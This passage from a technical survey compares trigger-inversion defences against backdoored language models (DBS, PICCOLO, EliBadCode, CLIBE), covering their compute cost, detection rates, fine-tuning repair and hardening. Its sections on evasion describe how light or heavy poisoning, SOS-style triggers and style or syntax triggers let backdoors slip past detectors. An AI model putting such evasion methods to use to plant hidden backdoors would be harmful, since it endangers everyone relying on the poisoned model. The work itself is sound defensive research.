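Extending only the best candidates makes a gradient-free search feasible. If the defender keeps the best 20 sequences at each length, as BABI does, and appends every token in BERT's vocabulary to each, searching sequences of up to three tokens takes about 1.25 million tests.

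### Counting runs of the model

Most of the cost comes from running the model on sentences. For one suspected label, the number of runs is

$$N \;=\; R \times S \times B \times n$$

where $R$ is the number of separate searches, $S$ the steps in each search, $B$ the sequences tested per step, and $n$ the number of clean sentences. The GCG row below combines the 512 sequences per step that Zou and colleagues used with an assumed 500 steps and 20 sentences.

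| Method | Searches | Steps | Sequences per step | Sentences | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 1 | 200 | 1 | 20 | 4,000 |
| PICCOLO | 2 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 60,000 |
| EliBadCode | 1 | 100 | 64 | 30 | 192,000 |
| GCG | 1 | 500 | 512 | 20 | 5,120,000 |

DBS and PICCOLO compute a gradient in every run, which roughly triples the computation, so their 4,000 runs are equivalent to about 12,000 runs without a gradient. GCG needs only one gradient per sentence at each step, which adds less than 1% to its total computation.

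The size of the vocabulary barely affects the computation or memory a DBS step needs. Blending all 30,522 embeddings at 10 positions takes about 234 million multiplications, while running BERT on 20 sentences of 100 tokens takes around 170 billion. The 305,220 token weights occupy only 1.2 MB. A larger vocabulary might still require more steps, since it contains more blends that could mislead the search.

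### Measured times

Shen and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows the average time per model, in seconds, on the TrojAI test sets.

| Task | DBS | ASCC | UAT | Genetic algorithm | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 202 | 209 | 251 | 1,736 | 3,076 |
| Named entities | 599 | 640 | 718 | 3,720 | – |
| Questions | 532 | 563 | 613 | 4,310 | – |

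DBS, ASCC and UAT take similar times because they all run for 200 epochs. UAT is slightly slower because it converts its result back to real tokens at every step. By the count above, the genetic algorithm should take about five times as long as DBS, but it took six to nine times as long.

T-Miner is slow because it trains a new generator for every model it scans. DBS would need 27 hours to scan all 480 sentiment models in the test set, while T-Miner would need 17 days.

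Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO took 279 seconds on DistilBERT sentiment models, 350 on BERT and 513 on GPT. Their version of GBDA took 281, 480 and 415 seconds, respectively. PICCOLO's extra time on GPT may come partly from its final check of single words and pairs. It keeps 40 candidate words for GPT, which gives 820 combinations to test, compared with 210 for 20 words.

On small recurrent networks, PICCOLO took 34 seconds and T-Miner took 1,790. T-Miner's running time therefore depends much less on the size of the suspect model than PICCOLO's does, presumably because T-Miner spends most of that time training its generator.

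### The memory needed for PICCOLO's word list

Liu and colleagues also tried word lists longer than the usual 7,000, but stopped at 21,000 because their graphics card did not have enough memory. The matrix that converts words into tokens probably explains this. It has an entry for every combination of word, slot and token:

$$7{,}000 \times 7 \times 30{,}522 \;\approx\; 1.5 \text{ billion}$$

At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 6 GB. For 21,000 words it takes 18 GB, and for 28,000 it would fill a 24 GB card before the model was loaded.

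These figures assume that PICCOLO stores the whole matrix, including the zeros. Each slot contains a single 1 among 30,521 zeros, so a program could store just the token's number, which would take less than 1 MB for 21,000 words. The program could instead multiply the matrix by the embedding table once, before the search, and keep the result, which would take about 450 MB. So the limit of 21,000 words seems to come from how the researchers programmed the search, and a defender could probably use a much longer list on the same card.

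### Labels, trigger lengths and positions

The run counts above are for one suspected label, but the defender doesn't know which label is the target. If the backdoor affects inputs of only one class, she may have to search every pair of original and target labels. A model with two labels has two such pairs, one with four has 12, and one with six has 30. At 200 epochs per pair, a full search of the six-label model would take 6,000 epochs.

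Shen and colleagues shortened the search for named-entity models, which had four or six entity types. They ran 20 epochs on each pair and continued with only the two pairs that had the lowest loss. For 30 pairs, this takes at most 1,000 epochs, a sixth of the full search. They adapted the idea from K-Arm, a method for scanning image models, and also applied it to ASCC and UAT, so the comparison of times is fair in this respect.

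The search may drop the right pair too early. After 20 epochs, DBS may still be using blends of tokens, which can have a low loss even for pairs with no backdoor. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the right pair failed to make the top two. It can't have happened often in their small test of named-entity models, since DBS caught 18 of the 20 backdoored ones.

The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is. In images, a search can start with a large patch and shrink it gradually, but Liu and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to do this with words. The defender could run a separate search for every length from one to ten tokens, but that would take ten times as many runs. DBS instead fixes the length at ten tokens, and EliBadCode fixes it at five.

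Increasing the fixed trigger length adds little computation in DBS, because each extra position only adds another set of token weights. In GCG, it increases the number of possible swaps. With 64 candidates per position, going from five positions to ten doubles that number from 320 to 640, so the defender has to test twice as many sequences per step to have the same chance of trying any particular swap.

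Some triggers work only in one half of a text, so PICCOLO searches twice, inserting the word vector at the beginning of each sentence in one run and at the end in the other. Liu and colleagues also tried random positions in the first and last quarters and the first and last halves. On DistilBERT models, detection accuracy was 0.917 at the two ends, 0.904 in the quarters and 0.875 in the halves. On GPT models, it was between 0.896 and 0.904 for all three. Two runs therefore seem to be enough, and searching at many more positions would probably not improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

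### How much a smaller vocabulary helps

EliBadCode's filter for valid Java names leaves about $1.0 \times 10^{21}$ possible five-token triggers for CodeBERT. Testing them all at 10,000 a second would still take about 3 billion years, so filtering alone doesn't make an exhaustive search practical.

The filter reduces the number of GCG steps needed to find a trigger. It keeps unusable tokens off the shortlist, so more of the 64 sequences that EliBadCode tests at each step contain plausible names. It doesn't reduce the compute per step, because EliBadCode tests 64 sequences whatever the size of the vocabulary.

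Sun and colleagues report that the search took between 23 and 53 minutes, depending on the task and model. This was much longer than DBS took on the same models. They credit the filter and the choice of trigger position with keeping the time down. In one model, a good position halved the epochs needed to find a trigger. However, the published algorithm always runs for its full 100 iterations, so a defender would save time only by stopping as soon as a trigger works.

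### Models with billions of parameters

The computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. BERT has about 110 million, so each run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 64 times as much computation. If the 200-second DBS search scaled the same way, it would take about three and a half hours.

GCG needs many more runs, 5.12 million in the table for a single suspected output. At 10,000 runs a second, they would take about nine minutes on a model of BERT's size. A model with 7 billion parameters would be slower and take about nine hours.

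EliBadCode's measured times suggest that 10,000 runs a second is optimistic. Its search took 26 minutes and 13 seconds for defect detection with CodeT5, a code model whose standard version has about twice as many parameters as BERT's. With two labels to scan, that is 384,000 runs, or about 240 a second. At that speed, the GCG search would take nearly six hours on CodeT5 and about eight days on a 7-billion-parameter model. Many defenders would probably need less time, because the sentences in a sentiment test tend to be shorter than programs and a faster graphics card would help.

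The search takes much less computation if the defender knows the target output and the trigger works as a prompt on its own, because she then doesn't have to average over clean sentences. Both conditions held in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where the two-day limit allowed 36 minutes per target string. Most teams found text that forced the output within that time.

When the target is unknown, the main problem is the number of searches, because a model that writes text has no short list of labels to go through. At nine hours per search, checking 1,000 possible outputs would take more than a year.

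Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and newer attacks are subtle. This conclusion seems too strong for a single search for a trigger that produces a known output, but reasonable for a search that has to cover every output an attacker might choose.

Reese and colleagues also describe *weight analysis*, which takes less compute. It looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has comparable models for reference. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Reese and colleagues therefore consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis also doesn't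 produce a trigger, so it can't supply the examples for this kind of fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on one larger model, StarCoderBase-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They say using it on bigger models would depend on having enough computing power, and suggest that the defender could reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training only a small number of additional parameters.

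### The search compared with the fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues timed both parts of the defence, and the table shows the results for models backdoored with the "testo_init" trigger. Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and UniXcoder is another model for code.

| Task and model | Search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 26 min 13 s | 1 min 4 s |
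| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 53 min 9 s | 8 min 10 s |
| Code search, CodeBERT | 32 min 25 s | 10 min 58 s |
| Code search, CodeT5 | 26 min 10 s | 30 min 18 s |
| Code search, UniXcoder | 50 min 50 s | 10 min 57 s |

In four of the five cases, the search took 3 to 25 times as long as fine-tuning. In the fifth, code search with CodeT5, fine-tuning took slightly longer. Sun and colleagues updated only the last layer of each model, which makes training faster, so the gap would probably be smaller if they had updated every layer.

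The balance may be different for DBS because its search is much faster. Shen and colleagues give no times for their fine-tuning, but they call the removal experiment time-consuming and ran it on only 60 models, compared with 1,548 for detection. For a small classifier, a few minutes of searching could easily take less time than training on 10% of the original data.

A defender who checks many models has to search every one for a trigger, but fine-tunes only those she flags. If she downloads 100 sentiment classifiers and two have backdoors, DBS takes about five and a half hours to scan them all, and she then has two models to repair.

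## When does the search miss a backdoor that is there?

A backdoor that the search misses never gets repaired. DBS and PICCOLO rely on three assumptions: the planted trigger has a low loss that can be reached by following gradients, it is among the sequences searched, and it is a fixed string. Each assumption can fail, and in some tests where this happened, the two methods missed most of the backdoored models.

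### A high loss, or no slope to follow

TrojAI's organisers varied the training of their backdoored models only within the usual ranges. A University of Southern California team examined training outside those ranges in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. The team first ran the released versions of PICCOLO and DBS on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's ninth round, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the backdoored models and 4% of the clean ones, while DBS flagged 69% and 17%.

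The team then trained its own backdoored versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The models classified film reviews or hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or a sentence structure. The team trained some models on the poisoned data at the usual intensity, some more lightly and some more heavily. It also added a third detector, which looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. Three detectors, two tasks and three types of trigger gave 18 comparisons. Light and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to detect than usual training did in 12 of the 18.

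The weight-based detector accounts for only six comparisons, so at least six of the 12 must involve DBS or PICCOLO. DBS missed more backdoors after heavy training, while PICCOLO missed more after light training. The weight-based detector isn't a reliable alternative either, since its detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

To find the cause, the team plotted the loss around a planted sentence. After heavy training, the loss was almost flat across a large area around the trigger. The team had expected such a model to react to the exact trigger but not to anything close to it. On a flat surface, the gradient does not guide the optimiser until it is near the trigger. DBS needs a wide zone of low loss to lead it there, and heavy training seems to remove that zone.

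After light training, the gradients still led the search to the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after the usual training. A search could therefore find the planted trigger and still classify the model as clean, because the loss would be far above any sensible threshold.

An average loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with how well these backdoors worked. Lightly trained models with a sentence trigger had an ASR of 74% on film reviews and 91% on hate speech. The plot covers one of these tasks, but the paper's text and the plot's caption differ on which. With two labels, any input that gets the target label has a loss below 0.69. If 74% of inputs are below that, the rest need an average loss of at least 17 to bring the overall average up to 5.0, so the model would have to give the target label a probability of less than one in ten million on those inputs. The team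 may have measured the loss on another scale. Light training plausibly leaves a higher loss, but the gap is probably smaller than the plot shows.

PICCOLO's misses may have a simpler cause in its ASR threshold of 90%. In the lightly trained models, the planted triggers themselves had an ASR of 74% to 91%, so most would fail the check even if PICCOLO found them exactly. This may also explain why PICCOLO detected almost nothing in the film-review models with the usual training, whose triggers had an ASR of 75% to 90%. A lower threshold might catch more of these models, but with more false alarms. It isn't clear why the word discriminativity analysis didn't help here.

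### What evasion costs the attacker

Shen and colleagues had tested a related weakness in DBS and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained backdoored models to keep the loss on triggered inputs from becoming very small, and strengthened this constraint in steps. At each step, they tested DBS on ten of these models and ten clean ones. Each cell below gives DBS's accuracy, followed by the planted trigger's ASR.

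| Pressure to evade | Sentiment | Named entities | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Low | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.96 |
| Medium | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| High | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.43 |

DBS falls close to chance only in the last row, where the backdoor works about half the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't easily evade DBS while keeping a high attack success rate.

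The accuracy in the table includes the clean models, so the results are less reassuring than they look. An accuracy of 0.80 means 16 correct answers out of 20. If DBS cleared all ten clean models, it missed four of the ten backdoored ones, and those backdoors still worked on 79% of inputs. The collapse in the last row is partly due to the design of the test. At that setting, training stops raising the target label's probability while it is still well below one half, so many sentiment inputs will keep their original label.

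The results from the University of Southern California further weaken the conclusion. The lightly trained backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of inputs, far more than the 43% to 53% in the last row. The heavily trained ones worked on 100% of inputs in five of the six combinations of task and trigger, and on 75% in the sixth. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%. An attacker could therefore hide a backdoor from DBS without making it less effective. The experiment by Shen and colleagues could not have shown this, because it changed how low the loss was at the trigger, whereas heavy training changes the loss surface around the trigger.

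This evidence comes from only one type of model, and the thresholds in the released tools were chosen for other models. The team suggests including lightly and heavily trained models when setting the thresholds. That could help when the search reaches a trigger with a high loss, but not when it never reaches the trigger.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to resist PICCOLO's search, ten for each of 12 combinations of trigger type and pressure. PICCOLO caught at least eight of the ten whenever the attack success rate was above 0.7. Its worst result was six of ten, at a success rate of 0.63. They then planted two, four or eight triggers in a model and tried to make each one affect different parts of the sentence embedding. PICCOLO still caught at least 88% of these models, probably because finding one trigger is enough. These attacks all targeted parts of PICCOLO that its developers thought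 vulnerable, but simply changing the training intensity seems to have hurt it more.

An attacker can also make the slope less helpful by choosing a trigger that works only when all of its words are present. The SOS attack does this by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers. In a test on 20 models backdoored with SOS and 20 clean ones, DBS classified 35 of the 40 correctly. Shen and colleagues got this result by raising the loss threshold to 1, from the 0.3 they used for two other attacks. A defender couldn't choose the threshold this way because she doesn't know which attack she faces.

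Even better searches may miss some backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) and Pichler and colleagues (2024) that detecting a backdoor is infeasible under specific assumptions.

### Triggers outside the search space

To test PICCOLO on triggers outside its list of about 7,000 words, Liu and colleagues built two longer lists, with 14,000 and 21,000 words. For each longer list, they backdoored 80 models using triggers made from the words it added. Half of the triggers were single words and half were phrases. The table shows the share of these models that PICCOLO detected.

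| List used in the search | Trigger words added by the 14,000-word list | Trigger words added by the 21,000-word list |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 words | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 14,000 words | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 21,000 words | 0.85 | 0.87 |

PICCOLO missed nearly half of the backdoored models when its word list lacked the trigger words, but its detection rate rose to between 0.83 and 0.87 once the list included them. A longer list is therefore an effective fix for triggers that are ordinary English words, but not for names, misspellings or invented words. It might also raise more false alarms. This test could not measure them because it included no clean models.

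More surprisingly, PICCOLO caught half of the models even without the right words in its list. False alarms don't explain this, since PICCOLO flagged only about 8% of clean models in round 6. The search may have found listed words that share tokens with the trigger or have similar embeddings, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

The PICCOLO paper argues that a defender can always fall back on searching over tokens, which can spell any word, and that the method's accuracy would then be at least 0.82. But this figure comes from the round 6 models, not from models with trigger words missing from the method's word list, so it isn't a guaranteed minimum.

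DBS searches over tokens, so it isn't limited to a list of words, but long triggers remain a problem for both DBS and PICCOLO. For example, PICCOLO missed most of the round 5 models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence about an "Outside Context Problem".

*CLIBE*, by researchers at Zhejiang University, independently tests PICCOLO on long triggers. They backdoored 40 BERT film-review classifiers with single-word triggers and 40 with long phrases, using 20 different triggers of each type. They chose phrases from ParaFuzz that are hard to invert. PICCOLO caught 38 of the 40 models with a single-word trigger and 28 of the 40 with a phrase, and flagged one clean model in 40 in each test. It recovered only a few words of some phrases and none of others, and when it recovered none, it often missed the backdoor.

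### Triggers that are not fixed strings

A *dynamic trigger* is a feature that many sentences can have without sharing any particular words. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger, turning "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Combination Lock replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "practically" for "almost". Other attacks rewrite the text in a style such as poetry, or add a continuation written by a language model. *CLIBE* calls the last kind a perplexity trigger, because it relies on how predictable machine-written text is.

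Both sets of developers report success in detecting backdoors with such triggers, although a search for a single string should fail because no one string could stand for all the sentences that carry the trigger. Shen and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean film-review models per attack and measured an accuracy of 0.95 for Hidden Killer and 1.00 for Combination Lock. Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.90 to 0.95 for Combination Lock across six pairings of data set and model, close to their results for Hidden Killer.

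The PICCOLO paper attributes this, much like the Hidden Killer results, to fixed words that the attack leaves behind. From eight Combination Lock models, PICCOLO recovered 17 words that flipped the classification of every test sentence, and all of them were much more common in the poisoned training data than in the clean data. The models had apparently learned the words that the attacker's rewriting program substitutes most often.

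*CLIBE* reports very different results. The table combines its tests on BERT models for four tasks, with 40 backdoored models for each task and trigger. The third column shows results for the paper's own detector.

| Trigger | PICCOLO | DBS | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 72 of 160 | 94 of 160 | 155 of 160 |
| Writing style | 33 of 160 | 36 of 160 | 157 of 160 |
| Sentence structure | 51 of 160 | 27 of 160 | 140 of 160 |

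No detector flagged more than 10% of the clean models in any of these tests. Results varied widely between tasks. For example, DBS caught 36 of the 40 restaurant and business review models with a machine-written trigger, but only six of the 40 models that detect toxic comments.

The results conflict most on Hidden Killer in BERT film-review classifiers, which all three groups tested. PICCOLO caught 18 of 20 backdoored models when Liu and colleagues ran it, but four of 40 in the *CLIBE* tests, where it also flagged four of 40 clean models. DBS had an accuracy of 0.95 in earlier tests, but caught three of 40 backdoored models in the *CLIBE* tests. Its AUC there was 0.27, so the backdoored models usually had a higher loss than the clean ones.

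The choice of threshold can't explain this. The Zhejiang researchers gave PICCOLO and DBS the thresholds that best balanced hits and false alarms while flagging at most 10% of clean models, and AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Shen and colleagues also seem to have set their thresholds after seeing the losses, so we can't tell from either group's figures how well the tools would work with a threshold fixed in advance.

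*CLIBE* attributes the difference to the clean sentences used in the search. A few inserted words may flip the model's predictions on one set of sentences but not another, because the model has learned a structure that the words only partly imitate. *CLIBE* calculates that a random choice of sentences allows an attack success rate of 0.8 less than 5% of the time. A defender would already need to know the trigger to pick favourable sentences.

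This is a good reason to distrust a result based on one set of sentences, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. If each model had its own random sentences and the chance of detection was below 5%, luck could hardly produce 18 detections out of 20. For luck to explain the result, nearly all the models would have to share the same favourable set, and something similar would have to happen on the other data sets.

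The two groups may also have run different versions of PICCOLO. *CLIBE* scores PICCOLO by the ASR of the words it recovers, which seems to leave out the discriminativity analysis. That analysis accounted for about a third of PICCOLO's detections in round 6, so omitting it could lower the results considerably. The omission can't explain why DBS failed, because DBS never had such a step.

A fair test would run all the tools on the same models with many random sets of clean sentences. Until someone does this, the results in *CLIBE* seem safer to rely on because they cover more kinds of trigger and far more backdoored models, although they come from researchers promoting a rival detector. The PICCOLO and DBS papers report no results for style triggers.

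CLIBE does better because it doesn't look for a trigger. It makes a small change to the weights in one layer so that a few texts get the suspected label, then checks whether the change has the same effect on other texts. In a backdoored model, the change usually does, apparently because it activates neurons that the backdoor uses.

The Zhejiang researchers also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face. CLIBE flagged three, but two looked normal in further tests. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts that had a machine-written continuation. The researchers suspect a planted backdoor, but an accidental weakness could cause the same errors.

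If that model does have a backdoor, CLIBE warns its users but gives them no string to insert into training examples. The researchers suggest removing the neurons whose weights change most during the test, but they did not try this as a repair.

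## How is the model fine-tuned against the inverted trigger, and how much of the backdoor goes?

Once a search has produced an inverted trigger and a suspected target label, the defender fine-tunes the model to break the link between them. She can use *gradient ascent* to push the model away from the target label when the trigger is present, or *relabelled fine-tuning* to teach it the correct label for those inputs. In most tests on classifiers, the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and clean accuracy fell by a point or two. The backdoor can remain despite a low ASR, because the same trigger may now push inputs towards a different label, and triggers that the defender never found may still work.

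### The two losses

Let $\hat t$ be the inverted trigger and $\hat y$ the suspected target label, and write $J(x,y)$ for the model's loss on text $x$ with label $y$. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over the clean texts, of

$$J(x,y) \;-\; J(x\oplus\hat t,\;\hat y)$$

The first term protects clean accuracy. The minus sign reverses the attacker's training goal, so the loss on the target label goes up. Relabelled fine-tuning has a plus sign and uses the correct label $y$ in both terms:

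$$J(x,y) \;+\; J(x\oplus\hat t,\;y)$$

The difference is easiest to see with two labels. Take a negative review that carries the trigger, in a model whose target label is "positive". Let $z$ be the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" (the logit), and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability of "positive". Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$ and relabelled fine-tuning minimises $-\log(1-p)$. Their slopes are

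$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p \;=\; 1-p, \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] \;=\; p$$

Both methods push $z$ down, but with very different force at different stages.

| Probability of the target label | Push from gradient ascent | Push from relabelled fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With a working backdoor, $p$ is close to 0.99, so gradient ascent starts with a gradient about a hundred times smaller than relabelled fine-tuning does. (Optimisers such as Adam reduce this difference somewhat, because they scale their steps to the size of recent gradients.) The gradient grows as the backdoor weakens, and is largest when there is nothing left to remove. Since $\log p$ has no lower limit, gradient ascent never settles, so the defender has to choose when to stop. In relabelled fine-tuning, the gradient starts large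 and shrinks as the model learns the right answer.

The two losses also treat positive reviews differently. Gradient ascent averages over all the clean texts, so it pushes the model away from labelling triggered positive reviews "positive", even though that label is correct. Relabelled fine-tuning trains the model to keep that label.

With more than two labels, gradient ascent can also raise a wrong label's score more than the right one's. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) shows that ascent lowers the target's score and raises every other score in proportion to that label's current probability. Suppose a sports article with a trigger gets 0.97 for "World", the target, 0.02 for "Business", 0.007 for "Sports" and 0.003 for "Sci/Tech". Ascent raises "Business" by 0.02 and "Sports", the correct label, by only 0.007.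 Relabelled fine-tuning raises "Sports" by 0.993 and lowers the other three.

The main results for text probably came from relabelled fine-tuning rather than gradient ascent, but the DBS paper isn't entirely clear about this. Shen and colleagues give the gradient ascent formula in the main part of the paper and refer back to it in the appendix. The appendix also describes taking 10% of the training data, inserting the inverted trigger into a fifth of it and marking those texts with their correct labels, the recipe Wang and colleagues used for images. This suggests relabelled fine-tuning because gradient ascent doesn't use correct labels for the triggered texts.

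Sun and colleagues' description of EliBadCode is ambiguous in the same way. They give the formula for gradient ascent, but write in one place that triggered programs get the target label and in another that these programs get the correct label. Ordinary training on the target label would strengthen the backdoor, so the first description makes sense only with gradient ascent.

### What fine-tuning removed from the TrojAI models

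Shen and colleagues repaired 60 backdoored models, 20 for each task, chosen at random from the TrojAI training sets. They measured clean accuracy and ASR on the full test sets.

| Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.980 | 0.051 |
| Named entities | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.032 |
| Questions | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.998 | 0.091 |

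On average, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. It could still have failed on a few models. An average ASR of 0.051 over 20 models could mean about 5% in each, or complete removal in 19 and a fully working backdoor in the other. Given the averages, at most one sentiment model, one question-answering model and no named-entity models could still have a fully working backdoor.

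The sentiment result also looks slightly too good. After the repair, the models misclassify about 11% of ordinary reviews. If those errors fall evenly on both labels and the ASR counts every triggered review of the other class, a negative review with the trigger is now less likely to be labeled "positive" than one without it. The trigger may now push the models toward "negative". A simpler explanation is that the ASR leaves out reviews that the model gets wrong anyway, but Shen and colleagues don't say whether it does.

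The experiments didn't include a comparison with fine-tuning on clean texts alone, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the inverted trigger.

### What fine-tuning removed from code models

Sun and colleagues did run that comparison. They tested EliBadCode against three attacks, each on three tasks and three models. CodePoisoner renames a function to "testo_init", and BadCode adds "rb" to the name of a function or variable. AFRAIDOOR uses gradients to compute names that disturb the model and poisons the training data with them. The table covers the two classification tasks and gives the lowest and highest ASR among the three models, in per cent. Sun and colleagues report the clean-data comparison for CodePoisoner and BadCode.

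| Attack and task | Before | After EliBadCode | After fine-tuning on clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner, defects | 98.48–100 | 0.15–2.39 | 92.25–98.80 |
| CodePoisoner, clones | 100 | 3.16–5.86 | 96.23–98.17 |
| BadCode, defects | 99.52–99.92 | 1.95–3.27 | 96.17–98.13 |
| BadCode, clones | 100 | 5.00–8.13 | 96.43–98.24 |
| AFRAIDOOR, defects | 95.31–96.43 | 9.71–10.58 | – |
| AFRAIDOOR, clones | 93.12–95.28 | 14.08–16.20 | – |

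Fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data with the same settings left the backdoors almost intact. This is good evidence that the inverted trigger is responsible for removing the backdoors, and it agrees with the results for images poisoned in the same way.

EliBadCode's headline result is for BadCode on defect detection, where the average ASR fell from 99.76% to 2.64%. Sun and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 0.01% there, but their table shows losses of 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. The 0.01 may be an average loss of about one percentage point written as a fraction.

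More of the AFRAIDOOR backdoor survives, and Sun and colleagues don't explain why. Its triggers are adversarial, so part of their effect may come from ordinary weaknesses in the model, which training against one inverted trigger would not fix.

The models' clean scores on clone detection rose by about two to three points after the repair. Fine-tuning on clean code raised them about as much, so the gain came from the extra training.

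The repair worked less well on code search, where the attacker wants a particular piece of code to rank highly whenever the query contains the word "file". That code normally ranks halfway down the results. The backdoor moved it up to 9–11% from the top. EliBadCode moved it back down to 24–26%, and clean fine-tuning moved it to 15–16%.

### Settings that affect the repair

Sun and colleagues tried inserting the trigger into different shares of the clean programs. A small share was enough to remove the backdoor, while a very large one lowered clean accuracy. For CodeBERT they chose 20%, about 218 programs.

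They also compared training the whole defect detector with training only its last layer. Updating every layer on so little data damaged clean accuracy, while updating only the last layer removed the backdoor without that damage. However, this leaves all the earlier layers exactly as the attacker trained them. The model probably still detects the trigger internally, but the new last layer doesn't use the signal. If somebody later replaced that layer to use the model for another task, the replacement layer could still use the signal.

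Repairing a clean model by mistake does little harm. When Sun and colleagues ran the same repair on clean defect detectors, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1 point.

### How closely the inverted trigger has to match

The inverted trigger doesn't have to match the planted one exactly. EliBadCode repaired the model backdoored with "testo_init" using a string that only partly resembled that trigger. Sun and colleagues also planted longer triggers, up to the ten-token "testo_init_retVal_getFrame", while EliBadCode still searched for five tokens.

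| Tokens in the planted trigger | ASR after repair, defects | ASR after repair, clones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.34% |
| 7 | 2.07% | 7.57% |
| 10 | 4.84% | 9.16% |

Half of the trigger was enough to remove most of the backdoor, although the remainder grew with the length.

If the inverted trigger is a poor match for the real one, fine-tuning can leave the whole backdoor in place, as happened when EliBadCode searched without its vocabulary filter. Sun and colleagues report that DBS had almost no effect on the backdoors in their code models, although elsewhere they call it the best of the three rival defences they tested. They compared it with EliBadCode in 18 combinations of attack, task and model, leaving out code search because DBS can't handle it. The attack success rate was significantly lower with EliBadCode in all 18.

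DBS removed more than 90% of the ASR in the TrojAI models, so it probably failed here because its search ended much further from "testo_init" than EliBadCode's did. A different group also ran each test, and each reported good results for its own method. Still, both tests are consistent with the view that fine-tuning succeeds when the inverted trigger activates the same mechanism as the planted one.

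Sun and colleagues also repaired their largest model, StarCoderBase-1B, which they had backdoored with CodePoisoner. After EliBadCode's repair, the ASR was 2.87% on defect detection and 5.17% on clone detection. With ONION, a defence that deletes suspicious tokens from the input, the ASR was 53.05% and 60.43%. StarCoder can write code, but here it only classified and searched code, so the test doesn't show whether the repair would work on a model's written output.

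### Repeating the search and the repair

An inverted trigger has a fixed length, and training against it mostly protects the model against triggers of that length. *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors*, a follow-up by the DBS researchers Shen, Liu and colleagues, reports this for a published film-review classifier with no planted backdoor. They used DBS to find triggers of every length from 1 to 64 tokens, which flipped 89.25% of the reviews on average. Repeatedly inverting 64-token triggers and training against them stopped long triggers from working, but short ones worked almost as well as before, and the average fell only to 61.82%. Choosing a random length each time lowered it to 56.25%.

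Covering every length at every step works, but takes about ten times as long. Their method, which they call *hardening*, instead looks for the shortest trigger that still works well:

1. For each pair of labels, find the shortest length at which DBS produces a trigger with an ASR above 0.80. Do this in both directions, from negative to positive and from positive to negative.
2. If one direction needs a much longer trigger than the other, the model already resists it better. Replace its trigger with a shorter one, of the length found for the weaker direction.
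3. Insert the triggers into texts and train the model for one step on the correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, normally searching only from the current length upwards.

Step 1 uses binary search, which discards half the range of trigger lengths after each test. This is valid only if longer triggers always work at least as well as shorter ones. That was true of the original model, but training against triggers of one length makes the ASR dip at that length, so later searches start from the current length. On one step in ten, chosen at random, the method also tries every shorter length and trains against the strongest trigger it finds. On the film-review classifier, hardening reduced the average ASR from 89.25% to 12.00%.

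Step 2 deals with a side effect seen in one model, where training against a 22-token trigger that turned negative reviews positive strengthened 22-token triggers that turned positive reviews negative. This probably happened because the method inserts each trigger only into texts of the class it attacks. A model that sees odd phrases only in negative reviews can learn to associate them with the negative label. Relabelled fine-tuning is therefore safest when the defender inserts the trigger into texts from every class.

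Shen and colleagues then hardened 30 models with planted backdoors, ten each for Hidden Killer, Combination Lock and SOS, using two passes over 5% of the training data. The average attack success rate (ASR) for each attack fell from 92–98% to 4–10%. This is a strong result because Hidden Killer uses sentence structure as its trigger and Combination Lock uses word substitutions, and no single inverted string can match either.

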